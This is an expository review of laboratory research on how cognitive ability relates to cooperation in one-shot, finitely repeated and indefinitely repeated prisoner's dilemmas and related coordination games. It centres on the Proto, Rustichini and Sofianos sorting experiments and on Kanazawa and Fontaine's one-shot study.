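# Cognitive Ability and Cooperation in Repeated Games

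## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and how cognitive ability is measured

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Economists and psychologists use it to study cooperation in the laboratory, where students usually play it for small sums of money. In some experiments, the players also take a reasoning test, and their scores help predict how they play. When the same two people play repeatedly with no fixed end, people with higher scores often learn to cooperate more, especially when the experimenter groups them with other high scorers. When two people play only once, or for a number of rounds known in advance, higher scores often go with less cooperation, though the findings there are mixed.

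This pattern can be read in three ways. First, ability may be a skill that helps people find and carry out the play that serves their goals, including keeping up profitable cooperation. Second, ability may sharpen self-interest, so that able people see sooner when defection earns more and act on it. Third, able people may care more about others, which would explain their cooperation but not their defections. The first two readings are easy to confuse because a skilful player with selfish goals fits both. They differ for a skilful player with generous goals, who under the first reading should keep cooperating even when defection earns more.

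Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, argue that greater cognitive ability does not simply make people play as game theory predicts. There is some evidence that it does in strictly competitive games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But Burks and colleagues ran a trust game, in which one player can send money to another, who can send some back, and found that people with higher IQ scores sent more at the outset. This took them further from the theoretical prediction for selfish players. In repeated games, the theory usually allows many outcomes, so there is no single prediction to compare people's play with.

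### One round, and a known last round

Most of the later experiments on ability and repeated play use the same set of payoffs, taken from *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011). Both players choose at the same time. In each cell, the first number is the row player's earnings in points and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
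|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| Player defects | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 50 points by defecting and 48 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Defecting earns more in both cases, so a player who wants only points doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. Game theorists call such an action dominant. If both players reason this way, they get 25 each instead of the 48 each they would have earned by both cooperating.

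These payoffs make defection only mildly tempting. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 extra points, while the cooperator loses 36. The larger worry for someone inclined to cooperate is meeting a defector, since cooperating then earns 13 points less than defecting would (12 instead of 25).

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which two players play once with no later consequences, both defect. In a finitely repeated game, the same two people play a number of rounds known in advance, so a player can punish a defection in a later round. Backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of the game to its start, still leads to defection in every round. In a ten-round game, both players defect in round ten because no round follows it. Both can foresee this in round nine, and since nothing they do then will change round ten, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies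 to each earlier round, back to round one.

The argument assumes that both players want only points and can follow the reasoning, and that each is confident the same is true of the other. Real players often depart from it. In their survey of the laboratory evidence, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) observe that cooperation in finitely repeated games is often much higher in the first round than in the last, and they treat the collapse near the end as characteristic of such games. A player who expects the partner to cooperate for a while has a selfish reason to cooperate too, then defect just before the partner does. Early cooperation in a finite game is therefore weak evidence of kindness, and it isn't necessarily a mistake.

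### Games without a known end

An indefinitely repeated game has no known last round from which to start backward induction. After each round, a computer draws a random number to decide whether the same pair plays another. The probability that they do is called the continuation probability, written δ. Economics papers often call these games "infinitely repeated" because a selfish, risk-neutral player should play them the same way as an endless game in which later points count for less.

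A supergame is one whole repeated game with the same partner. The first round always takes place, the second with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. These probabilities add up to an expected length of 1/(1 − δ) rounds, which is 4 rounds when δ is 0.75 and 2 when it is 0.5. The expected number of remaining rounds stays the same however long a pair has played, so there is no round in which reputation stops mattering. In the 2011 experiment, supergames at δ = 0.75 lasted 4.42 rounds on average, and the longest lasted 23. At δ = 0.5, the average was 1.96 rounds and the longest lasted nine.

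Players seem to understand reasonably well how many rounds to expect at a given continuation probability δ. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó asked participants how many rounds they expected, and 71 per cent gave the exact answer at δ = 0.5 and 56 per cent at δ = 0.75. The experiment also compared these games with finitely repeated games of the same expected length, and people cooperated more when the end was uncertain.

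A strategy for a supergame is a complete plan that specifies what to do after every possible history of play. Four simple strategies come up throughout this research. A player using Always Defect or Always Cooperate makes the same choice in every round, regardless of what the partner does. A player using Grim Trigger cooperates until the partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the supergame. A player using Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies what the partner did in the previous round, so if the partner returns to cooperation, the player does too. Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat are both forms of conditional cooperation.

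Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, draw these strategies as small machines to show how much each demands of the player. The two unconditional strategies have a single state, so the player has nothing to remember or update. Grim Trigger has two states, "cooperate" and "punish", and a player who moves to "punish" never returns to "cooperate". Tit-for-Tat has the same two states, but the player may have to switch in either direction after every round. These strategies are easy to follow on paper, but a player has to apply them repeatedly without error over the ninety-eight rounds with changing partners that participants played.

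The survey finds that Always Defect, Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat account for most of what people do. When Dal Bó and Fréchette had players specify their strategies outright, with the payoffs above and δ = 0.75, 35 per cent chose Grim Trigger, 30 per cent Tit-for-Tat, 12 per cent Always Defect and 8 per cent Always Cooperate.

### When cooperation pays

Whether cooperating earns more than defecting depends on δ and on the strategy a player expects the other to use. Suppose the choice is between Grim Trigger and Always Defect. Two players who both use Grim Trigger cooperate throughout and earn 48 points each per round. If Always Defect meets Grim Trigger, the defector gets 50 in the first round and the other player gets 12, and both get 25 per round thereafter. Adding up a player's points over the expected number of rounds gives the expected total for the supergame.

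| Player's strategy and partner's strategy | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim Trigger against Grim Trigger | 192 | 96 |
| Always Defect against Grim Trigger | 125 | 75 |
| Grim Trigger against Always Defect | 87 | 37 |
| Always Defect against Always Defect | 100 | 50 |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Against a partner who uses Grim Trigger, always cooperating is worth 48/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation is at least as good when 48 ≥ 50 − 25δ, that is, when δ is at least 2/25, or 0.08. Because the temptation to defect is so small, an 8 per cent chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation between two such players, and both 0.5 and 0.75 are far above this threshold.

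That threshold assumes that each player is sure of the other's strategy. Suppose that a share p of partners use Grim Trigger and the rest use Always Defect. At δ = 0.75, choosing Grim Trigger gains 67 points when the partner also uses it (192 against 125) and loses 13 when the partner always defects (87 against 100). The expected gain and loss are equal when 67p = 13(1 − p), which gives p = 13/80, or about 16 per cent. At δ = 0.5, the possible gain is only 21 points. The possible loss is still 13, because a Grim Trigger player cooperates with a defector only in the first round, however long the supergame lasts. The equation becomes 21p = 13(1 − p), which gives p = 13/34, or about 38 per cent.

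At δ = 0.75, Grim Trigger earns more than Always Defect if roughly one in six partners also plays Grim Trigger, while at δ = 0.5 the required share is nearly two in five. Replacing Grim Trigger with Tit-for-Tat doesn't change these figures, because both strategies play the same way against a constant defector and against each other. The required share also depends on the payoffs. In a version of the game where mutual cooperation earned 32 points instead of 48, Dal Bó and Fréchette put the share at 81 per cent with δ = 0.75, and at δ = 0.5 cooperation was no longer an equilibrium.

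### Why theory leaves the outcome open

Mutual Grim Trigger and mutual Always Defect are equilibria at both values of δ. A player who is certain of meeting a defector can do no better than to defect. There are many more equilibria between these two. According to the folk theorem, if the future counts for enough, almost any pattern of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could secure alone can be an equilibrium outcome. A player could therefore understand the game perfectly and still not know what to do without predicting how their partner will behave. For the same reason, nobody can deduce from the theory alone whether able players will cooperate.

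Experience changes how often people cooperate. With the payoffs in the table, 57 per cent of the students in the 2011 experiment cooperated in the first round of their first supergame, both at δ = 0.5 and at δ = 0.75. Averaged over the first rounds of all their supergames, the cooperation rate was 39 per cent at δ = 0.5 and 85 per cent at δ = 0.75. These figures come from only 46 and 44 students, in three sessions each, but the pooled data in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, which cover 2,415 people in fifteen papers, show a similar pattern. In the survey, by the seventh supergame, people cooperated in the first round 49 per cent of the time where cooperation could be an equilibrium and 14 per cent of the time where it could not.

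In the pooled data, cooperation rates were high only in games where cooperating pays even if few partners cooperate. One measure of this, used in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, is the share of cooperative partners a player needs for cooperation to pay, given above as 16 and 38 per cent. Other people's choices also mattered. A player whose last partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open with it in the next supergame. Small early differences between groups can therefore grow, including when experimenters sort players into groups by test score. When Proto and colleagues did so, the groups' cooperation rates diverged at δ = 0.75, but at δ = 0.5 cooperation stayed similar and low in both groups, apart from one unusual session.

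### What the tests measure

In this research, cognitive ability means performance on a reasoning test. Economists have mostly used pattern tests such as Raven's matrices, along with the Cognitive Reflection Test, according to a review of the field, *Intelligence in Experimental Economics* (Sofianos, 2025).

A Raven item is a three-by-three grid of abstract figures with the bottom-right figure missing. The test-taker works out the rule governing the rows and columns and picks the missing figure from several options. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues gave participants ten minutes for twelve such items of increasing difficulty. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) used a similar eleven-item test from a public collection. These tests contain no words and require no school knowledge. They measure fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason through unfamiliar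 problems, and scores on them correlate strongly with performance on other demanding mental tasks.

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of a few short problems, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but the right answer is five. Scoring well takes some arithmetic and the habit of checking a first thought. The SAT, an admissions test that many American universities use, is a much longer exam in reading, writing and mathematics. It also tests reasoning, but scores depend on vocabulary and mathematics learned at school too, and therefore on the quality of the schooling. The SAT is useful for research because scores already exist, including averages for whole universities.

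None of these tests measures everything that careful play might need. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues also had participants make twenty-five choices under risk and scored how consistent those choices were. Consistency correlated only mildly with the Raven score, so a person can be good at spotting patterns and still follow a plan erratically.

Nearly all of these players are students, at New York University, Warwick or Purdue for example, and universities admit people partly on examinations that reward the same abilities that these tests measure. The scores therefore bunch together in the upper part of the population's range. When an experimenter splits such a sample at the median, the "low" group is low only compared with its classmates. Proto and colleagues acknowledge that a student sample may hide differences in who thinks of which strategy, because a typical college student can work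 out the natural equilibrium of these games by simple inspection.

A narrow range of ability in a sample also weakens correlations. Suppose ability and some measure of play correlate at 0.40 in the whole population, and a university's students have half the population's spread in ability. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among those students will be about 0.21. Short tests add noise, which usually weakens it further. A null result in a student sample is therefore poor evidence that ability is irrelevant, and even a positive result is not enough to predict how people far below the tested range would play.

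### Cooperation rates and motives

The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative. It measures behaviour, and two different traits can raise it. Strategic competence is the ability to find and carry out the play that best serves one's goals, whatever they are. A cooperative disposition is a stable tendency to benefit others even when doing so brings no personal benefit.

At δ = 0.75, a purely selfish player who expects to meet enough conditional cooperators will cooperate in every round, because sustained cooperation earns 192 points and defection earns 125. A kind player will do the same, so an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell them apart. One-shot play separates them only imperfectly. Suppose a player values each point that goes to the partner at a fraction w of a point of their own. In the one-shot game above, a player who cooperates with a cooperator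 gives up 2 points and gives the partner 36, so they will prefer to cooperate if w exceeds 2/36, or about 0.06. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 13 points and gives the partner 25, which requires w above 0.52. With payoffs like these, a player who expects the partner to cooperate needs only a little kindness to do the same, far less than one who expects defection. Two groups could therefore show different one-shot cooperation rates because they differ in what they expect of others, even if they care about others equally.

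Researchers have tried to measure motives more directly. Dreber and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, compared repeated play with behaviour in the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. People who gave more in the dictator game also cooperated more in indefinitely repeated games, but only where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Where it could, most players said they cooperated mainly to earn the most points in the long run. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens, players could choose one action in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated less if the round was the last, and few returned a partner's cooperation when doing so could not affect later rounds.

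Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude from such results that people cooperate in these games mainly for strategic reasons. They also find no robust evidence that altruism or intelligence has a systematic effect where cooperation can be an equilibrium. Their conclusion about intelligence is now out of date. It relied on an early version of the experiments by Proto and colleagues, which grew to 792 participants and found a large effect of intelligence at δ = 0.75. The conclusion about motives has held up better. When Proto and colleagues asked players whether they had cooperated because it felt right or because it made them feel nice, the higher- and lower-scoring groups gave similar answers. Self-reported motives are weak evidence, but nothing in these answers suggests that the group that cooperated more did so out of greater kindness.

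## The view that ability helps people sustain cooperation that pays

If ability helps people find and carry out profitable play, more able people should cooperate more than others where lasting cooperation is profitable. The difference should shrink where cooperation is less profitable or takes little skill to keep up. The experiment by Proto and colleagues tests both predictions and is the best evidence for this view. *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2014) reported the first results, which covered only the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The full study, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019, covered four games. The detailed figures come from its December 2017 working paper.

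### Sorting students by test score

Nearly all the participants were students at the University of Warwick. They came to the laboratory on two days, with one day in between. On the first day, they had thirty seconds for each of thirty Raven items. The experimenters never mentioned intelligence, and they paid £1 for each correct answer on three items picked at random. Participants also filled in a personality questionnaire. The experimenters then split them at the median Raven score. On the second day, the upper half played in one session and the lower half in another.

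Everyone in a session played the same repeated game for 30 or 45 minutes, with a new anonymous partner for each supergame. A total of 130 students played the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.75, in eight sessions of 12 to 20 people. The average Raven score was about 20 out of 30 in the four high-score sessions and about 14 in the four low-score ones.

An experimenter can't assign ability at random, so the two groups might have differed in other ways that affect cooperation. Proto and colleagues compared them on personality, cultural background and other characteristics, and only the Raven scores differed significantly, though the groups could still have differed in an unmeasured trait that affects cooperation. Conscientious students did not score higher on the Raven test, which makes it less likely that the scores mainly reflected effort.

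The players did not know how the experimenters had grouped them. When the experimenters asked about a hundred of them afterwards, only one or two mentioned intelligence. High scorers therefore had no special reason to expect able partners at the start. Knowing a partner's ability can change how people play. In a later experiment, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that disclosing it reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers had less trust in partners of lower ability.

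### How the groups came apart

At δ = 0.75, the two groups cooperated at similar rates in their first five supergames. After that, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-score sessions, while in the low-score sessions it ended at about 40 per cent. Small differences in each round accumulated into this gap. Low scorers were more likely than high scorers to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Both groups usually defected after a partner's defection, high scorers slightly more often.

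Proto and colleagues also estimated which strategies the players were using by finding the mix that best fit their choices, allowing for some errors. In the first five supergames, an estimated 39 per cent of the high scorers and 37 per cent of the low scorers used Always Defect. The table shows the estimates for the last five supergames, along with the average points per round that each strategy would earn in each group against that group's mix of strategies.

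| Strategy at δ = 0.75 | High-score sessions: share | Points | Low-score sessions: share | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation | 87% | 46.9 | 53% | 36.4 |
| Always Cooperate | 9% | 46.5 | 3% | 32.0 |
| Always Defect | 4% | 32.7 | 44% | 29.0 |

The two groups began with nearly the same share of constant defectors. Among the high scorers these almost disappeared, and among the low scorers they became slightly more common. (The final estimates for the high scorers cover only 48 of the 66.)

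The low scorers who always defected earned less money than they could have. In the low-score sessions, more than half the players cooperated conditionally, far above the roughly 16 per cent needed to make cooperation more profitable than defection. A constant defector who switched to conditional cooperation would have earned about 7 more points per round, a gain of roughly a quarter. Since even a player who cared only about points would have done better by switching, stronger selfishness can't explain these defections, and weaker concern for others can't explain them alone. The players must have failed to see that cooperation was more profitable, or failed to keep it up.

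The players had less information than the researchers. Each saw only their own supergames, and Proto and colleagues point out that nobody in the room knew the overall mix of strategies. A player who always defects also never finds out that a Grim Trigger partner would have gone on cooperating. To find out, the player has to cooperate in the first round of a new supergame and risk a loss. High scorers may have been quicker to try this, or better at working out the result without trying it.

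### The effect of extra practice

High scorers decided faster, and because each session lasted a fixed time, they played more rounds, averaging 116 against 80 in the low-score sessions. They might have cooperated more simply because they had more practice. To check this, Proto and colleagues looked at the last five supergames that all the sessions had reached, when both groups had similar experience. In those supergames, 21 per cent of high scorers used Always Defect and 74 per cent cooperated conditionally, compared with 43 and 50 per cent of low scorers.

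The gap in constant defection was thus 22 percentage points with equal experience and 40 points at the end of the sessions. Practice widened the gap, but it already existed before the high scorers got their extra rounds. By chance, the first five supergames were longer in the low-score sessions, averaging 3.6 rounds compared with 2.3 in the high-score ones. Players whose supergames lasted longer tended to cooperate more in this experiment, so this difference should have helped the low scorers.

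### When high and low scorers play together

In another eight sessions, Proto and colleagues mixed 110 students with high and low scores. Cooperation rose among players above and below their session's median score, though it stayed higher among those above it. By the last five supergames, 24 per cent of the lower-scoring half used Always Defect, compared with 44 per cent when low scorers played only with each other.

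Over the first twelve supergames, the cooperation rate was 14 percentage points lower in the low-score sessions than in the mixed ones. (The paper's text gives this as "14 percent", but the regression measures percentage points.) Players in the low-score sessions also earned about 3.5 fewer points per round. Part of that loss reflects the low scorers' own play, but when Proto and colleagues held each player's own score constant, being in a low-score session still lowered earnings by about 3 points per round. The high-score sessions did not differ significantly from the mixed ones, so separating students by ability harmed the low scorers without measurably increasing cooperation among the high scorers.

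Proto and colleagues suggest that able players teach the others. Able players cooperate with cooperators and reliably punish defectors, which makes it easier for a partner to learn which behaviour pays. The more and less able halves of the mixed sessions earned nearly the same by the end, which is evidence against the alternative that able players exploited partners who were slow to punish defection. However, the data do not show that high scorers intended to teach anyone, since a player who uses Tit-for-Tat purely to earn points will have the same effect on a partner.

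Most of the benefit of ability in this experiment came from having able partners. With equal experience, expected earnings were 39.9 points per round in the high-score sessions and 33.6 in the low-score ones, a difference of 6.3. The best available strategy would have earned 42.4 in the high-score sessions and 36.8 in the low-score ones, so a player who chose perfectly would still have earned 5.6 points more among high scorers. The remaining 0.7 points came from low scorers being further from the best response to their own group. A low scorer who moved to a high-score session would therefore have gained much of the benefit without becoming any better at reasoning.

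### When the future counts for less

A general liking for cooperation could also have produced the result at δ = 0.75. To check, Proto and colleagues repeated the experiment with 110 other students and the same payoffs, but lowered δ to 0.5. In seven of the eight sessions, cooperation was low by the end or had never become established, and the high-score groups did little better than the low-score groups. In the low-score sessions, cooperation fell from about 50 per cent at the start to very low levels.

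In one high-score session, cooperation rose instead. Proto and colleagues treat this session as an anomaly and plot it separately. Leaving it out because of its result makes the groups look more alike. With all sessions included, the high scorers cooperated in 39 per cent of their choices and the low scorers in 28 per cent. That gap is still much smaller than at δ = 0.75, where the figures were 69 and 43 per cent. The unusual session had only ten players, the fewest in this treatment, so a few determined cooperators could have raised its cooperation rate.

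Mutual cooperation was still an equilibrium for these students at δ = 0.5, but conditional cooperation earns more than constant defection only if more than about 38 per cent of partners also cooperate conditionally. In the last five supergames, an estimated 40 per cent of high scorers and 23 per cent of low scorers did so. Conditional cooperation would therefore have earned high scorers almost the same as constant defection (30.2 against 30.0 points per round), but it would have earned low scorers less (25.2 against 27.9).

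Both groups moved towards defection when cooperation stopped being clearly profitable, and Proto and colleagues conclude that able people do not cooperate unconditionally. For the high scorers, conditional cooperation would have earned about as much on average as always defecting and given their partners many more points, so players with even slight concern for others should have preferred it. Yet an estimated 60 per cent of them always defected. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 18 percentage points, and the players could not have known how close the two payoffs were. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that the high scorers cooperated at δ = 0.75 mainly out of kindness.

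### Three games that separate temptation from difficulty

After seeing the first prisoner's dilemma sessions, Proto and colleagues formed a more specific hypothesis about why the groups differ. They drew on goal neglect, a finding by the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues. In Duncan's task, people read out letters from pairs of symbols, and occasionally a plus or minus sign told them which side to read from. People with lower scores on intelligence tests were more likely to ignore the sign, even though they could state the rule correctly when asked. Proto and colleagues propose that, in a similar way, a player who has in effect agreed to cooperate can neglect that plan, despite knowing it, to gain a few points now by defecting.

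If this view is right, the groups should differ only in games where breaking an agreement brings a short-run gain. To test this, Proto and colleagues chose three more games, all with δ = 0.75. They chose these games after forming the hypothesis, so the results are a better test of it than the data that suggested it.

In the Battle of the Sexes with Compromise, each player chooses between a demanding action and a modest one. If both choose the modest action, they earn 48 each. A player who alone switches to the demanding action gets 52 and leaves the other with 12, but if both choose it, they get 10 each. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the pair does best over time if both keep choosing the modest action, even though either could earn more in any single round by switching.

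In the Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt the stag earn 48 points each. A player who hunts a hare earns 25 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone earns nothing. Once both are hunting the stag, a player who switches to the hare immediately earns 23 points less, so neither is tempted to switch.

In the ordinary Battle of the Sexes, the players earn points only if they settle on one of two outcomes. One gives 48 to the first player and 25 to the second, and the other reverses these amounts. The fair arrangement is to take turns, but the players can't talk and have to work out the order through their choices. Once they are taking turns, a player who breaks the pattern usually earns nothing in that round.

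The next table shows how often players broke an established arrangement. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, this means defecting right after a round of mutual cooperation.

| Game | Immediate gain from breaking the arrangement | How often players broke it | Relation to Raven score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 points | 2.5% | High scorers broke it less |
| Battle of the Sexes with Compromise | 4 points | 7.4% | High scorers broke it less |
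| Stag Hunt | None | 0.8% | No significant relation |
| Battle of the Sexes | None | 1.9% | Weak, significant only at the 10% level |

In the compromise game, which 104 students played, the high-score groups reached the compromise more and more often, while the low-score groups moved away from it. The high-score groups earned an average of 37.5 points per round, and the low-score groups earned 32.9. In the Stag Hunt, both soon settled on hunting the stag and earned nearly the same amount, 45.2 and 44.5 points.

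The Stag Hunt result would be weak evidence on its own, because both groups came close to the maximum of 48 and the game may have been too easy to show a difference. The Battle of the Sexes is more useful because it was hard for everyone. The two groups earned similar amounts, 23.9 and 23.1 points, and both fell far short of the 36.5 points that perfect coordination would have brought on average. Difficulty alone therefore does not produce the gap in earnings, and the temptation to break a profitable arrangement seems to matter too.

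Ability made some difference in the Battle of the Sexes. High scorers coordinated slightly faster and were over 10 percentage points more likely to take turns, even late in the session. Low scorers more often repeated the same outcome, so one player kept getting 48 points and the other 25. Average earnings hardly differed because taking turns doesn't raise a pair's total. Taking turns is more complicated to work out without talking than repeating one outcome, which fits the skill view. But it also divides the points more evenly, so high scorers could have done it partly because they cared more about fairness.

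Another weakness of the hypothesis is that when a player defects after mutual cooperation, an observer can't tell whether they forgot the plan, misjudged its value or decided to take the extra points. Proto and colleagues count all such defections as errors because none of the strategies they identified in the data prescribes them. Finding out whether such mistakes can account for the whole difference requires an experiment that controls how players carry out their strategies.

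### Warmth, caution and stated motives

In a post for LSE's business blog, Proto and colleagues contrast three possible sources of cooperation: warm feelings, good norms and "insightful self-interest". To examine the first two, they sorted more groups of students by personality instead of ability and had them play the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.75. They used agreeableness, which includes altruism and trust, to represent warm feelings, and conscientiousness, which includes dutifulness and self-discipline, to represent adherence to norms.

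Among the 114 students sorted by Agreeableness, the more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more often in the first round. As players gained experience, cooperation rose in both sets of groups and the difference became small, although Proto and colleagues again plotted one unusual session separately. The more agreeable students seem to have started with more goodwill, while the others learned that cooperation paid.

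Ability had the opposite pattern, with no clear difference in cooperation at the start and a large one later. If high scorers had been warmer people, they should have cooperated more from the start, as the agreeable students did. Raven scores and Agreeableness were also almost uncorrelated (−0.02) in the ability sessions at δ = 0.75. This supports the view that high scorers learned to cooperate during the session rather than arriving more inclined to do so.

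Conscientiousness lowered cooperation. In the first five supergames, an estimated 31 per cent of players in the highly conscientious groups used Always Defect, compared with 12 per cent in the less conscientious groups. Proto and colleagues traced the effect to one component of the trait, cautiousness, which they measured with statements such as "Jump into things without thinking" (scored in reverse). A cautious player avoids the risk of cooperating with a defector, even when taking the risk would pay on average.

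The published abstract describes both personality effects as transitory, which fits Agreeableness better than Conscientiousness. The less conscientious groups cooperated 16 percentage points more than the mixed sessions over the supergames that all the players completed, and in the last five supergames the shares using Always Defect were still 5 and 20 per cent respectively. The two sets of groups also differed in some other characteristics, so the cause is less certain than in the ability sessions. The finding matters for the skill view because caution can make people defect in a game where cooperation pays, so a low cooperation rate is not always a sign of poor reasoning or selfishness.

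High and low scorers gave similar answers about whether they had cooperated because it felt right (p = 0.74) or nice (p = 0.24). Both p-values are above 0.05, so the data do not clearly show a difference between the groups. But they don't establish that the groups had the same motives, particularly since the experimenters asked these questions in only some sessions.

Another problem is that players answered the questions after the game, when many of the high scorers had spent most of an hour cooperating profitably and many of the low scorers had been defecting on each other. Those experiences may lead people to explain their choices differently even if they began with the same values, and people may also give the answer that makes them look good. The questions concerned cooperation that had often been profitable, so the answers can't show who would have kept cooperating at a real cost.

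In the high-score groups, players took longer to defect than to cooperate, while the low-score groups showed no significant difference. Proto and colleagues interpret this to mean that cooperation had become the default for high scorers, so that only defecting required thought. Habit alone could produce the same pattern, because people are usually faster at whatever they do most often. High scorers cooperated in most rounds by the end, while low scorers had no such settled routine. Response times can show that cooperation had become routine, but not why players adopted it.

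### How firmly the experiment supports the skill view

The choices of the 130 students in the main comparison were not independent. Everyone in a session could meet everyone else, so one persistent defector could discourage several partners, who might then treat others differently. The regression that compares separated and mixed sessions nevertheless treats its 240 players as independent observations, so it probably overstates the precision of the result.

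A stricter test treats each session as a single observation, which leaves four high-score and four low-score sessions. Eight sessions can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the probability that all four high-score sessions would finish above all four low-score ones by chance is 1 in 70. Proto and colleagues report similar patterns in the individual sessions, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but eight sessions are too few to measure the size of the gap precisely.

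Comparisons between players in the same session avoid part of this problem, because those players share the same pool of partners. Across all the prisoner's dilemma treatments, which included 526 people, players with the highest Raven score had an estimated cooperation rate about 31 percentage points higher than players with the lowest, after controlling for personality, sex and age. This gap covers the full range of scores in the sample, so the expected difference between two typical students is much smaller.

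The results also come almost entirely from the University of Warwick. Proto and colleagues ran the prisoner's dilemma only there, although about half the participants in the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes were at the University of Minnesota, where behaviour was broadly similar. They used one set of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, with only a small temptation to defect. A larger temptation might widen the gap in cooperation between more and less able people, if the more able are better at resisting it, or narrow the gap, if more of them decide that defecting is worthwhile.

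## The view that ability makes people defect when cooperation does not pay

High scorers at Warwick learned to cooperate in a game where lasting cooperation earned more than defection. Cooperation earns less than defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and in the last round of a finitely repeated game. If ability makes people better at pursuing their own interests, able people should defect more than others in both situations.

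On this view, more able players defect because they notice sooner that cooperating with a stranger they will never meet again means giving up money and getting nothing back. This is easy to miss because cooperating is usually a sensible habit in daily life, where most people we deal with can return a favour or damage our reputation. Collins quotes and disputes a bolder version in *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, which holds that intelligence serves defection better than cooperation because defection takes trickery and deception. The laboratory game can't test that version, since both players choose at the same time and a defector doesn't need to deceive anyone.

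The reasoning is harder when players know which round is last. For example, in a ten-round game, mutual cooperation might earn each player €2 a round and mutual defection €1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets €2.80 and the cooperator gets nothing. Against a partner who cooperates until someone defects, a player earns €20 by cooperating throughout, €20.80 by defecting only in round ten, and €11.80 by defecting from the start. A selfish player with such a partner should therefore cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. But if the partner also plans to defect in round ten, defecting in round nine earns €19.80 and waiting until round ten earns €19, and each further step of this reasoning moves the first defection one round earlier.

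On this view, able players who want only money should defect more in one-shot games. In finitely repeated games, they need not cooperate less overall, but they should stop cooperating earlier.

Few people apply backward induction all the way to the first round. Selten and Stoecker found in 1986 that experienced players cooperate until shortly before the end and then defect, as Kawamura, Miura and colleagues (2021) recount in *Behavioral change and cognitive ability in repeated prisoner's dilemma game experiments*. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the parameters of the game strongly affect how much people cooperate at the start, although under backward induction they should make no difference.

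### A single choice against a stranger

Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics. Paired players sat in separate rooms, never met, and each chose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing.

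Each participant sat alone in front of a white screen and had five minutes to decide. The screen stayed blank for a randomly chosen group. The others saw a video of a young man playing the same game and occasionally looking up into the camera. Afterwards, everyone had twenty minutes to take a 33-item Raven-type test.

Of the 38 people at or below the median score, 53 per cent cooperated, compared with 37 per cent of the 30 above it. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because with groups this small, a gap at least as large would occur about one time in five even if ability had no effect.

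The stronger evidence comes from a regression that uses each person's exact score and holds sex and the video constant. Each additional IQ point lowered the odds of cooperating by about 4 per cent, and a difference of 15 points nearly halved them. The estimate is very imprecise, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for 15 points runs from a fall of 4 per cent to one of 72 per cent. When Kanazawa and Fontaine analysed the two halves of the sample separately, they found the effect only in the lower half. Among people above the median, higher scores went with slightly higher odds of cooperating, but this result was not significant.

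### The evolutionary explanation

Kanazawa and Fontaine explain their result with what Kanazawa calls the Savanna Principle, the idea that the human brain has trouble with situations that did not exist where humans evolved. They argue that our ancestors almost never dealt anonymously with someone they would not meet again, so people tend to treat the laboratory game as an ordinary exchange, in which others may find out what they did. Kanazawa also argues that general intelligence evolved to handle unfamiliar problems, so more intelligent people should be better at recognising that nobody will find out.

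The video increased cooperation from 35 to 56 per cent. Kanazawa and Fontaine think participants reacted to the image as if a real person were present. If they are also right about intelligence, the video should have affected lower scorers more. This prediction connects the two parts of their theory. The video multiplied the odds of cooperating nearly elevenfold in the lower-scoring half and had no effect in the upper half, but the groups were so small that this difference was not significant. Kanazawa and Fontaine accept that they have no statistical support for the prediction.

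The main finding does not need an evolutionary explanation. People could have learned to cooperate from years of dealing with people they would meet again, and those who reason well may be quicker to see that the instructions describe a partner they won't meet again. The experiment can't distinguish a learned habit from an inherited one. The video might also work without confusing the brain. Watching someone consider the same choice might lead participants to picture the partner as a person or to expect cooperation, but the experimenters did not ask what they expected.

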